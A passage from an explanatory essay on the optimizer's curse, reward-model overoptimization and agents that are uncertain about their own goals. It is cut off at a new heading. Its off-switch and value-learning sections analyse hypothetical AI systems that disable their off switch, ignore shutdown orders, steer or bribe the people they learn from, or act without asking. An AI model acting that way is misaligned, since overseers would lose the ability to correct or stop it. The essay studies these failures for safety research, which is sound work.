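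The correction depends on the accuracy of the prior. If the hospital believes that the true values have a variance of 4 when they have a variance of 1, it will multiply its estimate by 0.8 and expect about 1.7 from a treatment worth 1.1. It can partly protect itself by learning the prior from the estimates. If it knows that its errors have a variance of 1 and sees that its estimates have a variance of about 2, it can infer that the true values have a variance of about 1. Gelman recommends hierarchical Bayesian inference, which is a method of this kind, and the parametric bootstrap, which needs no prior. In the parametric bootstrap, the hospital simulates new data as if its current estimates were the truth, repeats the selection on the simulated data, and measures how far the selected treatments fall short of their simulated estimates.

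### Subtracting a margin

Roger Dearnaley proposes a different correction, borrowed from particle physics, where researchers who search for a signal in many places expect some large fluctuations by chance. Among 40 options with normally distributed errors, about two estimates will be off by two standard deviations or more, and one of those will probably be too high. He therefore reduces each estimate by two standard deviations of its error and chooses the option with the highest result. For 200,000 options he would use five standard deviations, although the same reasoning gives about 4.4 for a normal distribution. He would also count only the options close enough to the top to be chosen by mistake. He admits that the calculation assumes normal, independent errors, which real agents will rarely have.

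If every estimate has the same error variance and the same prior, shrinkage and subtraction both leave the ranking unchanged. The two methods can produce different rankings when some estimates are more reliable than others. Suppose there are two options, each with a standard normal prior.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation of the error | 1 | 0.1 |
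| Estimate after shrinkage | 1.5 | 1.29 |
| Estimate minus two standard deviations | 1.0 | 1.1 |

An agent that shrinks its estimates picks A, and an agent that subtracts two standard deviations picks B. If the prior and the error sizes are right, the second agent does worse by 0.21 on average, and A has about a 62% chance of being the better option. Subtraction also greatly lowers the estimates of options that already look bad. If an estimate is −1 and its error has a standard deviation of 3, shrinkage moves it up to −0.1, because such a noisy estimate is weak evidence, while subtracting two standard deviations moves it down to −7.

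A utility function is supposed to include any dislike of risk already, so an agent that subtracts a margin from utilities because it dislikes risk counts that dislike twice. A better reason for the margin is that unfamiliar options are often worse than they look. An agent that believes this can put it into the prior. If options like A have a prior mean of −1 and the same variance as before, A's posterior mean is 1.0, halfway between −1 and 3, and the agent picks B. The agent would then be cautious because of evidence about such options, and it could become less cautious if they turned out well.

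### Uncertain probabilities

Dearnaley presents his correction as an answer to Nate Soares, another LessWrong contributor, in a dispute over "Knightian uncertainty". The term comes from the economist Frank Knight and refers to uncertainty that people supposedly can't express as a probability. Soares had argued with somebody who would say only that his credence in a coin landing heads was between 0.4 and 0.6, and who judged each bet by its worst expected result within that range. (Infra-Bayesianism is a more developed theory that also judges actions by the worst case.) Soares replied that the term describes ordinary limits of a reasoner, such as not having thought of the right hypothesis or being unable to put a precise number on a feeling. He says the reasoner still has to settle on a credence when it acts, and should use the average if several seem possible.

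Suppose an agent thinks the right credence in heads is either 0.2 or 0.8, with an even chance of each. The average is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so a ticket that pays $1 on heads is worth $0.50 to the agent, the same as it would be to an agent that knows the coin is fair. For a single bet on a single toss, uncertainty about the probability doesn't change the value of the bet.

After seeing one toss, the two agents have different credences about the next. If the coin lands heads, the agent that knows it is fair still has a credence of 0.5 in heads on the next toss. By Bayes' theorem, the other agent now has a credence of 0.8 that the coin is biased toward heads, so its credence in heads on the next toss is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The agents also disagree before any toss about the chance of two heads in a row, which is 0.25 for the first agent and 0.34 for the second.

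They would also pay different amounts for information. If the ticket costs $0.60, neither agent should buy it now. Suppose an expert can tell the uncertain agent which way the coin is biased. Half the time the answer will be 0.8, and the agent will buy the ticket at an expected profit of $0.20, so the advice is worth up to $0.10. It is worth nothing to the agent that knows the coin is fair. Soares accepts all this, and says that a reasoner who expects its credence to change a lot has good reason to delay a decision or look for more evidence, and can do so as a normal Bayesian.

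Dearnaley agrees with Soares about single bets. He argues that the distinction matters when an agent chooses among many options, because it then needs to know how wrong each estimate might be. He is right that error differs from risk here. A gambler who picks the lottery that looks best out of a thousand has reason to expect disappointment if he guessed the odds, but not if he knows them, however risky the lotteries are.

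But this is a reason to correct the estimate, and it doesn't show that a single number is too little to act on. Once the hospital has shrunk its estimate from 2.2 to 1.1, it has an ordinary expected value. The correction already accounts for the size of the hospital's errors, so there is no need to penalize the option for them again, and Soares is right on this point. The correction can matter even when the hospital is considering only one treatment. Suppose that treatments of a certain kind have an average value of −1, with a variance of 1, and the hospital estimates that one of them is worth 0.5, with an error variance of 1. The posterior mean is −0.25, so the hospital should turn the treatment down even though the raw estimate is favorable.

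### Optimizing a learned reward

AI developers are unusually well placed to measure selection on error. To train a chatbot, they often ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a "reward model" to predict these preferences. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Each score is an estimate of how good an answer is, so this training selects strongly for high estimates. Researchers call the resulting selection on error a case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

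Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran a well-known early experiment on GPT-3-era models. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true values. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of the labels. In one test they generated *n* answers to a question and kept the one that a proxy scored highest. As *n* grew, the true score of the chosen answer first rose and then fell. It followed the formula

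*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β are constants for a given proxy. The distance *d* measures how far the selection has moved the answers away from the original system's usual ones. (It is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence.) The true score peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at α/β all the benefit is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000 and then found that it held up to 60,000. When they used reinforcement learning instead of selection, the curve had a slightly different formula but also rose and fell.

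Ordinary shrinkage can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues derive the same factor as above, the variance of the true values divided by the total variance, and note that if normal errors were the only problem, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher true score on average. Shrinking every score by the same factor also couldn't prevent the fall, because it wouldn't change which answer wins. Gao and colleagues mostly attribute the fall to answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and then gives high scores to answers that are far too long.

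A Bayesian correction can handle this in principle if it allows for occasional large errors. Suppose the true values are standard normal, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%. If an option's estimate is 3, the error is probably from the first group, and the posterior mean of the option's true value is about 2.3. If the estimate is 6, the error is almost certainly from the second group, and the posterior mean is about 0.06. The agent should therefore prefer the option with the lower estimate.

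The same rise and fall appears in training methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the chatbot directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judges the answers.

A developer can also simply stop early. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far training should go if the reward model has learned from *M* comparisons. In their model, the true values are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and *K* is the limit on the KL divergence. No method can gain more than

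σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. They conclude that *K* should grow roughly as the logarithm of the amount of data. A lower limit wastes some of the data, and a higher one risks optimizing the reward model's mistakes. More data raises the ceiling slowly. If every answer is relevant, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%. They also tested the predicted effect of data, using a large reward model in place of people again. The best true score grew roughly in line with the square root of log *M*, although in the noisiest tests with their smallest reward model, log *M* itself fitted slightly better.

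One step in their proof implies that the optimizer's curse disappears if the reward model's score for each answer is the posterior mean of its true value. The expected score of the chosen answer then equals its expected true value, whatever method makes the choice. An agent with such scores could optimize them as hard as it liked without expecting to be disappointed. Limiting *K* is a substitute for having such scores.

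Other researchers try to measure how uncertain each score is, commonly by training several reward models and looking at how much they disagree. The developer can then lower an answer's score where the models disagree, which is close to what Dearnaley recommends. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) work out where such a penalty could come from. If the reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance *s*², their Bayesian derivation gives a score of μ + *s*²/2β, where β is a constant that the developer sets (unrelated to Gao's), so uncertainty makes the answer more attractive. The penalized score, μ − *s*²/2β, comes from imagining an adversary who can make the rewards worse but is penalized for moving them away from what the developer believes.

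In the earlier example, A has a posterior mean of 1.5 and a posterior variance of 0.5, and B has 1.29 and 0.01. With β = 1, the first formula gives 1.75 for A and 1.29 for B, and the second gives 1.25 for A and 1.28 for B, so only the second favors B. The bonus in the first formula depends on a special assumption that Hahami and colleagues make about how rewards relate to good answers. An agent that just maximized expected utility would apply neither the bonus nor the penalty. The penalty in the second formula protects against the worst case and doesn't follow from Bayes' rule.

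It may still work well in practice, because disagreement and unfamiliarity can signal the large mistakes that ordinary shrinkage misses. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then penalizes answers whose features it predicts poorly. In the paper's experiments, choosing the highest-scoring of *N* answers with this penalty gives better results as *N* grows, whereas without it the results improve and then get worse, as is familiar.

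*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses something closer to shrinkage. In one of its examples, a chatbot gives four answers to a request for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer gets a score of 8 and a rambling one gets 20, which pulls the average up to 9. A common training method pushes the chatbot away from the useful answer and strongly toward the rambling one. Pan and colleagues multiply each score's distance from the average by signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance), with a separate noise variance for each answer. If the rambling answer's score is very uncertain, that score hardly affects the training.

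The evidence for their method is mostly about prediction. On the half of the test answers that it is most confident about, it explains 54% of the variance in people's ratings on one dataset, against 53% for the best competing methods, and 98.5% against 95.5% on another. They leave to future work broader tests of what happens when a chatbot trains on the corrected scores. The uncertainty estimates also vary in quality. *RewardUQ* (2026), in which researchers at ETH Zurich compare the main methods, finds that quality depends most on the size of the underlying model and what it was trained on beforehand, and that most earlier projects could have made better design choices.

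### Would a fixed correction do?

An agent that takes its raw estimates at face value will expect too much from its choices, and it will sometimes choose badly when some estimates are noisier than others. It needs a correction, but it may not need any credence about its own errors. The hospital's staff could follow a written rule to halve every estimate without knowing about the errors, although whoever wrote the rule had to know about them. In the case with ten treatments, the staff would do exactly as well as a Bayesian who had thought carefully about how often she is wrong.

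Training can produce the same rule without anybody writing it down. Suppose a system predicts a treatment's true value by multiplying the raw estimate *v* by a number *c*, and training adjusts *c* to make the average squared error of the predictions as small as possible. With the same prior and errors as before, that average is

τ² − 2*c*τ² + *c*²(τ² + σ²),

which is smallest when *c* = τ²/(τ² + σ²). This is the Bayesian factor, though the system contains no prior and no record of how large its errors are.

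A fixed factor fails when conditions change. If the error variance rises from 1 to 3, the winning estimate among ten treatments averages about 3.1. Staff who still halve it will expect 1.5 from a treatment that is worth only 0.8. Halving every estimate also goes wrong when reliability varies. If A's estimate were 2 instead of 3, halving would give 1.0 for A and 0.65 for B, and the staff would pick A, although B is worth 1.29 on average. A more flexible rule could use a different factor for unfamiliar treatments, and training could find that rule too. The uncertainty estimates of Pan and colleagues are a step toward such a rule. They might count as the reward model's simple model of itself, but the chatbot that trains on the corrected scores doesn't have to represent the uncertainty.

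An explicit self-model is more useful when the news is of a kind nobody planned for. Suppose the hospital learns that one laboratory's equipment was faulty in March. Someone with credences about the sources of error in the estimates can work out which treatments' estimates to revise and by how much, even if nothing like this has happened before. A rule to halve every estimate gives no guidance on this.

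But the self-model's error sizes also need a source, usually past cases. Pan and colleagues calibrate their uncertainty estimates on examples from the training data, and acknowledge that the estimates may become unreliable if the chatbot's answers drift far from those examples. Similarly, a doctor may have learned from a hundred routine operations how far off her estimates tend to be, but that may not tell her how far off she will be when she plans an operation nobody has tried.

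## Can an agent be uncertain about its own utility function, and what would that change?

A value learner of the kind Daniel Dewey proposed is uncertain about its utility function much as the doctor is uncertain about the tumour. The design interests AI safety researchers because an agent that doubts its goals might let people correct it. Whether it would let them depends mostly on what it still expects to learn.

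### Credences over utility functions

To evaluate an action *a*, Dewey's agent considers every history *h*, meaning everything it might observe and do from beginning to end, and calculates

Σₕ P(*h* | *a*) × [ Σᵤ P(*u* | *h*) × *u*(*h*) ].

Here P(*h* | *a*) is the probability of history *h* if the agent takes action *a*, and P(*u* | *h*) is the credence the agent would have in utility function *u* at the end of that history. *Value learners & wireheading*, an informal account of the design, describes a drone that can take a sandwich to your workplace or your home. If the drone might get a message from you on the way, it scores the histories in which you write "home" using the credences it would have after reading that message.

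The doctor whose patient plays the violin had a credence of 0.6 in a utility function that counts years of life and 0.4 in one that gives priority to the patient's hand. The last row of the table averages the two functions, using those credences as weights.

| | Operate, type A | Operate, type B | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life | 90 | 20 | 60 |
| Hand first | 40 | 10 | 70 |
| Weighted average | 70 | 16 | 64 |

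A colleague who is certain that the last row is the right utility function, and who has a credence of 0.75 in type A, would value the operation at 56.5 and the drug at 64, exactly as she does. If neither of them expects any more evidence about what the patient wants, they will agree about every choice, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which one has doubts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that this equivalence is well known in AI and depends on the agent being unable to learn more about its reward.

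If the patient can say what he cares about most, the two doctors place different values on asking him. If he says years of life, the uncertain doctor will operate, which is then worth 72.5. If he says his hand, she will use the drug, which is then worth 70. Her average is 0.6 × 72.5 + 0.4 × 70 = 71.5, so asking is worth 7.5 to her but nothing to her colleague, who thinks he already knows the answer.

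How unsure an agent is of its goals is a poor guide to how cautiously it will act. It has a reason to wait or to ask only if it expects to learn something that could change its choice. A doctor with a credence of 0.5 in each utility function, and no way of finding out more, has no such reason, so she prescribes the drug.

### What counts as evidence about a goal

Dewey's formula contains the term P(*u* | *h*), and somebody has to decide what goes into it. A test result bears on the type of the tumour whatever the doctor thinks about tests. An agent's observations bear on its utility function only through a rule that its designers give it, such as a rule that whatever its programmer calls good is probably good. Armstrong is explicit that a "correct" utility function here means one that is correct by the agent's own rule, and that the agent could ignore the true morality even if there were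 one. (Whether a final goal can be mistaken in some further sense is a separate question.)

An agent uncertain about its own utility function faces a puzzle if it acts on the one it thinks more likely. Suppose it knows that it maximizes expected utility, has a credence of 0.6 in one utility function and 0.4 in another, and picks the option that the first favours. It then reasons that an agent with the second function would have picked something else, so the first must be its own. Its credence in the first function rises from 0.6 to 1, although it has received no outside information.

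The agent has used the wrong likelihoods. It chose by the weighted average, so it would have made the same choice whichever candidate was correct. The choice therefore has probability 1 on both hypotheses, and conditionalizing on it leaves the credence at 0.6. The designers can get this right, but they have to specify which events are evidence about the goal and which are only consequences of the agent's present credences.

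For a person, the line is harder to draw. A doctor choosing a treatment for herself may well discover how much she minds a numb hand by noticing which option she shrinks from, since feelings she could not have put into numbers influence her choice. She may also find out by thinking. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) cites a 1936 distinction by the philosophers John Dewey and James Tufts between people who know what is right but struggle to do it and people who can't tell how their values fit together. The second group needs reflection, not willpower, but Dewey and Tufts gave no formal model of reflection. Conditionalization isn't an obvious model of it, because reflection brings no new evidence. The student's doubt about 17 × 24 raises the same difficulty.

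### A common scale

The weighted average also assumes that the candidates share a scale. Multiplying every score in a utility function by 10 does not change what that function recommends by itself, but it can change the average a lot. Suppose the doctor's credence in the hand-first function is only 0.05. The operation then averages 70.5 and the drug 60.5. If she had written that function's scores as 400, 100 and 700 instead of 40, 10 and 70, the drug would average 92 and the operation about 85, so her choice would change to match a function that she thinks is almost certainly wrong.

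Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, calls the problem of how to weight competing objectives the exchange rate problem and doubts that it always has a solution. His example is an agent torn between a population's total wellbeing and its average wellbeing. A weighting that looks sensible for today's population could become absurd if technology allowed a much larger one, because the total would grow until the average no longer affected any decision.

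Eckersley would give the agent either an incomplete ranking, on which some pairs of outcomes are not equally good even though neither is better, or credences over rankings, such as 0.7 that A is better than B and 0.3 that B is better. He is motivated partly by population ethics, where several plausible principles together imply a cycle in which each population in a list is better than the one before, but the first is better than the last. He proves that an agent can escape such a cycle only by leaving at least two of the comparisons open, because if it left just one open, the others would settle it.

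This avoids an arbitrary exchange rate, but the agent may then have no best option. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, or look for an option that is clearly better, but admits that none of these is ideal. Such an agent is unsure of its goals but can't maximize expected utility over them, so Dewey's formula isn't the only way to represent this doubt.

### Steering one's own education

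An agent that learns its values from other people can influence what they teach it. Armstrong notes that it could ask leading questions, choose whom to ask, question people when they are tired, bribe them, or take over the communication channel and send itself the answers. He uses an example based on an Eddie Izzard comedy sketch to show when an agent would have a motive to do this. An agent has a credence of 0.5 that baking cakes is good and 0.5 that causing deaths is good. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is good.

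A badly designed agent judges its future actions by its present credences. It reasons that if it asks, it will produce either one cake or three deaths, each with probability 0.5, and that each outcome has only a 0.5 chance of being worth anything. It therefore values asking at 0.5 × (0.5 × 1) + 0.5 × (0.5 × 3) = 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Dewey's formula avoids the mistake because it uses the agent's credences at the end of each history. The agent will bake only if it has learned that cake is good, and cause deaths only if it has learned that death is good, so asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.

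The formula still allows a subtler problem. Suppose the agent has worked out that its programmer would answer "cake", but its rule changes its credences only when it hears the answer. Asking is now worth 1, because the agent would bake one cake and be sure that this was good. Not asking is still worth 1.5, so the agent deliberately stays ignorant. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would instead be eager to ask, and would give up something else of value to get the answer.

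A Bayesian who updates by conditionalization can't expect evidence to move her credence in a particular direction. If the doctor's credence is 0.6 and a test would move it to either 0.9 or 0.3, she must think the two results equally likely. Armstrong's remedy requires the same of credences about utility functions, so that nothing the agent does can change the average of the credences it expects to end up with. An agent that satisfies this condition and knows that the answer will be "cake" already believes that cake is good.

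The condition has to hold given any fact, as well as on average. Suppose the agent can make three of the easier option or one of the harder, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths are easier. If someone reliable tells it that the good option is the harder one, its credence in each utility function stays at 0.5, but its expected utility falls from 1.5 to 1. An agent whose rule changed only on hearing this would avoid being told.

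Values differ from tumours in these cases because the programmer's answer, which was supposed only to report which utility function is correct, can *make* one correct by the agent's rule. A doctor who aims to do what her patient wants on reflection gains nothing by asking him a leading question, since it doesn't change what he wants on reflection. If her goal were to do whatever he says, she would have a reason to get him to ask for something easy.

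Armstrong isn't sure how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and he worries that the condition may be too strong to be useful. He also describes a simpler agent that switches from one utility function, *u*, to another, *v*, when it gets a signal. At the switch, it receives a constant that makes up for any difference in expected utility. If it expects 10 from continuing with *u* and 4 from adopting *v*, it gets *v* plus 6, so it has no motive to cause or prevent the switch. But it also doesn't care what it will want later. If it cares about cakes today and will care about bread tomorrow, it will use up all the flour today to make one extra cake.

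### The off-switch game

The best-known argument for making AI systems uncertain about their goals comes from a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed. A machine is considering an action on behalf of a human. It aims to do what is best for her but does not know exactly what she wants. It can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0. Or it can propose the action and let her either allow it or switch the machine off.

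Suppose the action is worth +10 with a credence of 0.6 and −10 with a credence of 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the human always decides correctly, deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because she blocks the action whenever it is bad. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, she also blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

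0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4.

| Credence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Defers if *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | 0.4 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 − 10*e* | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 − 10*e* | 0.001 |

When the stakes are equal, the machine defers exactly when the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is certain, it defers only to a human who never makes mistakes. Unequal stakes change the threshold. If the bad outcome were −100 instead of −10, then for a machine with a credence of 0.95, the expected value of acting would be 4.5 and that of deferring would be 9.5 − 14.5*e*, where *e* is the human's error rate. The machine would therefore defer if *e* were below about 0.34.

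Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result for a human who makes no mistakes. The machine then never loses by deferring, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For a machine whose beliefs about the action's utility follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and a human who sometimes errs, they show that the advantage of deferring is

σ² × *s* − |μ| × *c*,

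where *c* is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess, and *s* is how much her chance of approving rises, on average, with each unit of utility. If vetoes came at random, like lightning strikes, *s* would be zero and the machine would have no reason to wait for them. Their example of a case in which it shouldn't wait is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool.

The original analysis of the off-switch game assumes a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the machine estimates the human's utilities from preferences she communicates. The paper proves that if she is not fully rational, the machine leaves its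 off switch alone only if it is uncertain about those utilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that a machine does the most good when its uncertainty about its utility function matches that of a correct Bayesian posterior. If a designer makes it more uncertain than that, it defers more and accomplishes less, and the loss is steeper when it has more actions to choose from. Their argument therefore supports accurate self-doubt, which gives people a reliable off switch only while it is large compared with their own error rate.

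### When the machine has learned what it can

As the machine learns, it moves down the table above. It started with a credence of 0.6 and deferred to anyone who was right more than 60% of the time. At 0.999, it would defer only to someone who made fewer than one mistake in a thousand. Eventually it may have no more evidence to collect. Any remaining uncertainty will then have no effect on its behaviour, as with the doctor who couldn't ask her patient anything, and it will act as if it were certain of the average. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

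The prospect of learning more can also affect what the machine does at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the human's veto is the only source of information about what she wants, and that a machine with other sources might disable its switch before learning from them. Suppose the machine's credence is 0.6, the human errs 10% of the time, and the machine could study her records until it erred only 1% of the time. Deferring now is worth 6 − 1 = 5. Disabling the switch, studying, and deciding for itself is worth 6 − 0.1 = 5.9.

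If a designer tried to block this by giving the machine a prior on which it can't learn what people want by watching them, the machine would learn nothing from a person reaching for the switch and would have no reason to defer. It would also resist having its prior replaced, because it would judge by its current prior that the new one would lead it to the wrong utility function. It would therefore resist a correction to how it learns, just as an agent with a fixed goal would resist a correction to that goal.

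Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, does not find this objection very compelling. If the machine began with a prior that included the truth and updated it properly, it would know what people want, and be doing it, by the time it stopped deferring. People couldn't switch it off, but they would have no good reason to. In his terms, it would be aligned but not corrigible. He thinks the hard part is getting to that point.

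That seems right about the ideal case, but it leaves out the case most people want an off switch for, where somebody has made a mistake in the design, including a mistake in the prior or in the rule for evidence. The machine would then be just as confident and just as unwilling to defer.

### Mistakes that the machine has no hypothesis about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey 2017) gives such a case. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to maximize a human's reward while inferring what that reward is. Carey's machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 in a good state and −50 in a bad one. The two states are equally likely, and only the human knows which is actual. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine scores the risky action in the bad state at +54 instead of −50.

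The faulty machine prefers the risky action in both states, so nothing the human tells it about the state changes what it does. In the 5% of cases where the machine is faulty and the state is bad, it causes a loss of 50. Those cases alone lower the human's average payoff by 2.5 per game, and no game can bring in more than 2, so her expected payoff is negative however she plays.

Carey then lets her order a shutdown before the damage is done. The faulty machine ignores the order because it values shutdown at 0 and the risky action at 2 or 54. It has credences about what she wants and updates them by Bayes' rule, but these are credences about the state. The mistake is in the function that turns states into rewards, and the machine has no doubts about that function.

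What if it did have doubts? Suppose the faulty machine knows that the state is bad and has a credence of 0.1 that its reward function contains a sign error. It first values the risky action at 0.9 × 54 − 0.1 × 50 = 43.6 and plans to take it. Then the human orders a shutdown. If people give this order 99% of the time when the machine has the error and 1% of the time when it does not, its credence in the error rises to

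(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.92,

and the risky action is now worth about −41. The machine shuts down. This is a good example of what Bayesian self-uncertainty can do, and it works even though the machine began by trusting its own reward function.

It works because the machine's hypotheses included "my reward function has a sign error." Carey gets similar failures from a wrong prior, and from a machine that can't distinguish two of its own actions. Such a machine could watch a human repeatedly choose the better action, believe it was predicting her perfectly, and then perform the worse one every time. To be safe against all such mistakes, it would need to be uncertain about everything that might matter, but Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable.

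Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that overrides the rest of the system. With a hard-coded response to the shutdown order, the human in his game can expect to gain 0.9. But the module fails if the machine can go around the point where she can give the order, because the faulty machine will take that detour. Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown makes the working machine shut itself down too. Making it indifferent to shutdown, by Armstrong's method, works if the detour is slightly worse for it and fails if the detour is slightly better. Carey thinks a machine without these defects is feasible, but he doesn't describe one.

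### Behaviour that fits opposite goals

Even if its prior includes the truth, the machine may not learn it. Suppose a man plays chess badly and loses. He may be a poor player who wants to win or an excellent player who wants to lose. In 2018, Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treated behaviour as the product of a person's preferences and a "planner", the way the person turns preferences into choices. They showed that any pattern of behaviour fits many different pairs of preferences and planner.

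For example, we can always describe somebody as perfectly rational and wanting to do exactly what she does. We can also describe her as perfectly anti-rational, always choosing the worst option, with the opposite preferences. Or we can say that she has no preferences and acts from habit. These descriptions predict the same choices in every situation, so no observation of her choices can favour one over another. A machine with a credence of 0.7 in the first and 0.3 in the second will still have those credences after a lifetime of watching her. (Bayesians usually come to agree as they share more evidence, but that requires hypotheses that make different predictions.)

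When hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here, because the absurd descriptions are about as simple as any other. A realistic account of a person has to describe her biases, limited memory and desires, while an account on which she wants to do whatever she does needs little more than a record of her behaviour.

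Some ambiguity is harmless. A household robot doesn't need to know exactly how much its owner values a clean kitchen, as long as it cleans fairly often. But the rational and anti-rational descriptions of a person imply opposite actions, and in the off-switch game they imply opposite interpretations of a veto. If the machine gives them equal credence, it learns nothing about whether the action is good when the person presses the switch. It has to start with assumptions about how people make mistakes, and it can't get these from behaviour alone.

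### When an agent would rather not ask

The claim that an uncertain machine will defer is closely related to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) points out that Good's agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize on whatever it learns. He doubts that AI systems will meet either condition.

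Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and others let an agent have a range of credences. Agents that follow either kind sometimes prefer not to learn. For example, an agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence because it could be misleading. One of Neth's referees suggested that designers could choose not to build such agents. Neth replies that many people are averse to risk and ambiguity and might want machines that share their attitude.

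Neth's point about conditionalization is a bigger problem for the case for Bayesian self-uncertainty. No known method of conditionalizing, exactly or approximately, is fast for all large problems. A machine's updating can also fail physically, as any mechanism can. An advanced agent will presumably realize this and give some credence to the possibility that it will fail to conditionalize. According to Neth, if that credence is above zero, there is some situation in which the agent maximizes expected utility by refusing free information.

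Suppose the machine that has a credence of 0.95 in an action worth +10 or −10 can consult an adviser who is never wrong. If it will misunderstand the advice and do the opposite with probability *r*, consulting him is worth 9.5 − 10*r*. Acting without advice is worth 9, so the machine should ignore him if *r* is above 0.05. The calculation is the same for a human who errs. The machine's doubts about its first opinion give it a reason to ask for help, but its doubts about what it would do with the help can outweigh that reason.

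An agent with small doubts about its updating can still seek advice, as the machine does at *r* = 0.01. The problem largely disappears if the human's veto stops the machine directly, because the machine then doesn't have to interpret the veto. It matters more when the machine has to work out how to respond to an instruction.

Neth's last objection concerns such a machine. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", gives the example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. In Neth's version, Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth any amount from −10 to 90 to her. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking Alice is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. But if Rob confuses her "yes" and "no" with probability *m*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*m*, so Rob will book without asking if the error rate is above about 1.2%.

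### When each side knows something different

In all of these games, the machine knows nothing about the situation that the human doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files, and her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system. Her AI assistant has code that works on only one of the versions. She knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version its code works on. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

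| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| She has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| She has version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, her best response is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The best arrangement therefore has the assistant bypass her half the time, even though it wants what she wants and she makes no mistakes. One reason is that when it does ask, she can infer that it has the code for 2.0.

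Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant loses nothing by always deferring if the human knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. But giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant asks about both kinds of code when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant asks about one kind and runs the other without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her one more message can also make it defer less.

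*Human Control* (2023) instead gives conditions under which a CIRL agent will shut down whenever an attentive human would ask it to. The human must never request an unnecessary shutdown, and the agent must know everything she has observed. These are demanding conditions for a safety device, especially if the human is busy and supervising a system that works faster than she does.

In Garber and colleagues' games, the human does better on average when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her, which fits Shah's view that an aligned machine need not accept shutdown. But the games assume that the assistant shares her payoffs. A real user who isn't sure of that might reasonably insist that it always ask, even if she then gets an average payoff of 1 instead of 7/4.

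## Is it a mistake in reasoning never to question a final goal?

The machine in the off-switch game has a reason to listen when the human objects to its plans, because its goal is to give her what she wants. A machine whose final goal is to make as much steel as possible has no such reason, unless her objection helps it make steel. Some critics think that such a machine would be reasoning badly, and that a highly intelligent one would notice this and reconsider its goal.

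### The nanny and the dopamine drip

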